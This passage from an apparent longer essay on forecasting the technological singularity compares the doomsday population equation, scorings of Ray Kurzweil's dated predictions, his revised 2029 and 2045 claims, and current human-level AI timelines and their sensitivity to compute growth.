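Accounts of when population left the curve differ by a quarter of a century. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) reports that the equation held through 1973, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure around 2000. The table shows that they differ because the growth rate and the total fell behind at different times. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but population had built up a lead by then and did not drop below the curve until the mid-1990s, about twenty years later.

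Population stopped following the curve because families had fewer children, from about five per woman in the 1960s to fewer than two and a half today. The equation would have failed even without this decline, because it eventually required growth of 15.5 per cent a year, which would mean every woman of childbearing age having about two babies every three years. In October 2026 the formula gave a population of about two trillion, while the real figure was slightly above eight billion.

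Much as Davidson does, Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could restore the broken loop between people and ideas. If he is right, the equation was wrong about people but may have described a feedback that machines could resume. Even then, its date would be no use, because it was calculated from human population growth.

A close fit was very weak evidence for the date. The margin of five and a half years covered errors in the data but not the possibility that the equation was wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100, with k at 1.17, also fits the record reasonably well. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limit to growth and fits reasonably well without reaching infinity. The original trio themselves showed that their curve could fail badly outside its range, since extending it backwards gives a world population of one person about 200 billion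 years ago, roughly eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it.

### Kurzweil's predictions, scored by himself and others

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for others to check how well his method works. The largest set comes from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Earlier that year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 102 of them as correct or essentially correct.

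In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the text into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers and a separate group recruited through the website Youtopia rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* used the same scale and told its 34 volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was.

| Scored by | Year predicted | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
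|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers for 2019 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The remaining predictions were partly correct or impossible to decide. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.

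Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and his assessors comes from the wording of his predictions. He wrote that displays built into glasses would project images onto the eye, and counted this as correct because a few such products existed and he had not said they would be common. In 2005 he told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming so small that people would carry them in their clothing. IEEE Spectrum points out that if smartphones fulfil this prediction, it had already come true when he made it.

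The percentages also depend on how an assessor divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction and a safe one together scored 50 per cent. Armstrong thought Kurzweil had done much better than chance and called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". But nobody knows what chance would score on such a list, and a fairer comparison would need other people's predictions from 1999 about the same subjects.

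None of these scorings separates predictions about hardware from those about social change, but the individual predictions can be sorted that way. Kurzweil did best on the trend he had measured. His formula for computing power per dollar was within a factor of four of market prices in 2017, though it was far too high by 2023. He did worse on the form the hardware would take. He had expected three-dimensional chips to be common by 2009, and defended this prediction by citing image sensors. IEEE Spectrum cites a survey's forecast that such chips would have only about 6 per cent of the market outside memory even by 2015. He also predicted carbon nanotube circuits for 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon.

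A reader of Armstrong's results argued in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much better. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks all arrived by 2019, some only just in time. Few people in 1999 would have predicted these from the methods then in use.

Kurzweil's social and economic forecasts were less accurate. He predicted that in 2009 the economy would still be expanding and computers would be pushing down prices in almost every industry. Instead, the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s. Consumer prices fell slightly, but because of the recession and cheaper oil. He also expected that by then software would do the teaching while teachers concentrated on motivation and well-being. In 2001 he predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every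 year. In the United States it was about 79 in both 2011 and 2024.

Five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were plainly false according to every assessor who rated them. All five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. The two predictions rated most accurate were that existing social problems would continue, with a human underclass still present and privacy still a political problem. Kurzweil was much better at predicting the price of computation than how people would use it, and a date for the singularity depends on both.

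### What Kurzweil has kept and changed

Kurzweil has not moved either date. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him calling 2029 his "consistent date" for a machine that passes a valid Turing test. In 2024 he still expected the singularity around 2045 and wrote that "we have kept on schedule".

Ray Kurzweil's 2029 forecast now looks far more plausible than it did to most experts in 2005. He has a 20,000-dollar bet on it with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor, under rules that require two-hour interviews. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a character. Two hours with an expert interviewer is a much harder test. Even if a machine passed, that would leave open whether it matched people at work, since conversation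 is only one ability.

Kurzweil has changed what he means by the singularity he predicts for 2045. His 2005 book, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, calls it "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He calculated its date by estimating when machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. In 2024 he defined it as the point at which people merge with AI, through virtual neurons in the cloud, and gain millions of times the computing power of their own brains. The two thresholds require very different amounts of computing power, so it would be surprising if both were reached in the same year.

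In 2010 Kurzweil still called the growth in computing power "doubly exponential", but his 2024 book describes it as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means ordinary exponential growth. The book reports an 11,200-fold gain in computing power per dollar over 18 years, or a doubling about every 16 months, but his 2045 date requires a doubling about every five months from the early 2030s.

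If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 16 months, starting from what a good graphics card delivered in 2023, 1,000 dollars would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until the late 2070s. Kurzweil could reply that better algorithms now do far more with each calculation, so the machines might need fewer calculations per second. This defence is reasonable, but it replaces his original calculation with a new one that he has not published in comparable detail.

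### What current forecasts mean by human-level AI

The most recent forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they concern different events. Kokotajlo's median forecast is mid-2028, meaning he thinks the event is as likely to happen before then as after. His forecast covers only programming, and the test is whether an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

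The AI Futures forecasts have moved later and then earlier. A new model in December 2025 put full automation of programming about three years later than the *AI 2027* model had, mainly because its estimate of how much AI would help along the way was lower. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to an earlier date. He and Lifland had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had previously estimated.

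Metaculus users expect "weakly general" AI in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must hold a convincing conversation, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. They expect the first "general" AI in October 2032. That system must also assemble a model car, so the date depends partly on robotics. About 1,800 people forecast the first event and about 1,900 the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the most demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent) and an even chance only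 some years later. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2028 and 2050. A system that writes all of a company's software could still be a poor lawyer, and the institute's date is for the automation of every desk job. But experts who agreed about the pace of AI would probably not expect the two milestones to be 22 years apart.

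### How slower compute growth would delay the dates

Most forecasts of early dates assume that developers will keep increasing training compute rapidly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examined what happens if that growth slows. They observed that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and they assumed that better algorithms come from research that itself needs compute. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

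The paper then applies OpenAI's projections of its future compute, in which growth slows. Under those projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than in a simple extrapolation.

The model rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If AI researchers could improve algorithms much faster without more computers, the delay would be shorter, and with strong enough feedback it might disappear. The estimate also relies on a period when compute and algorithms advanced together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

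If the model is roughly right, a milestone that is slightly behind schedule when compute growth slows could arrive years late. Aschenbrenner similarly argued in *Situational Awareness* that the current pace of investment cannot last and that AGI will either arrive this decade or take much longer. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs doubles about every five and a half months until 2030 and every three and a half years after that, once spending can grow no faster than the economy. On METR's longer trend line, a milestone that is one doubling of the time horizon away in 2030 would have taken another six months at the old pace, but would take about four years at the new one.
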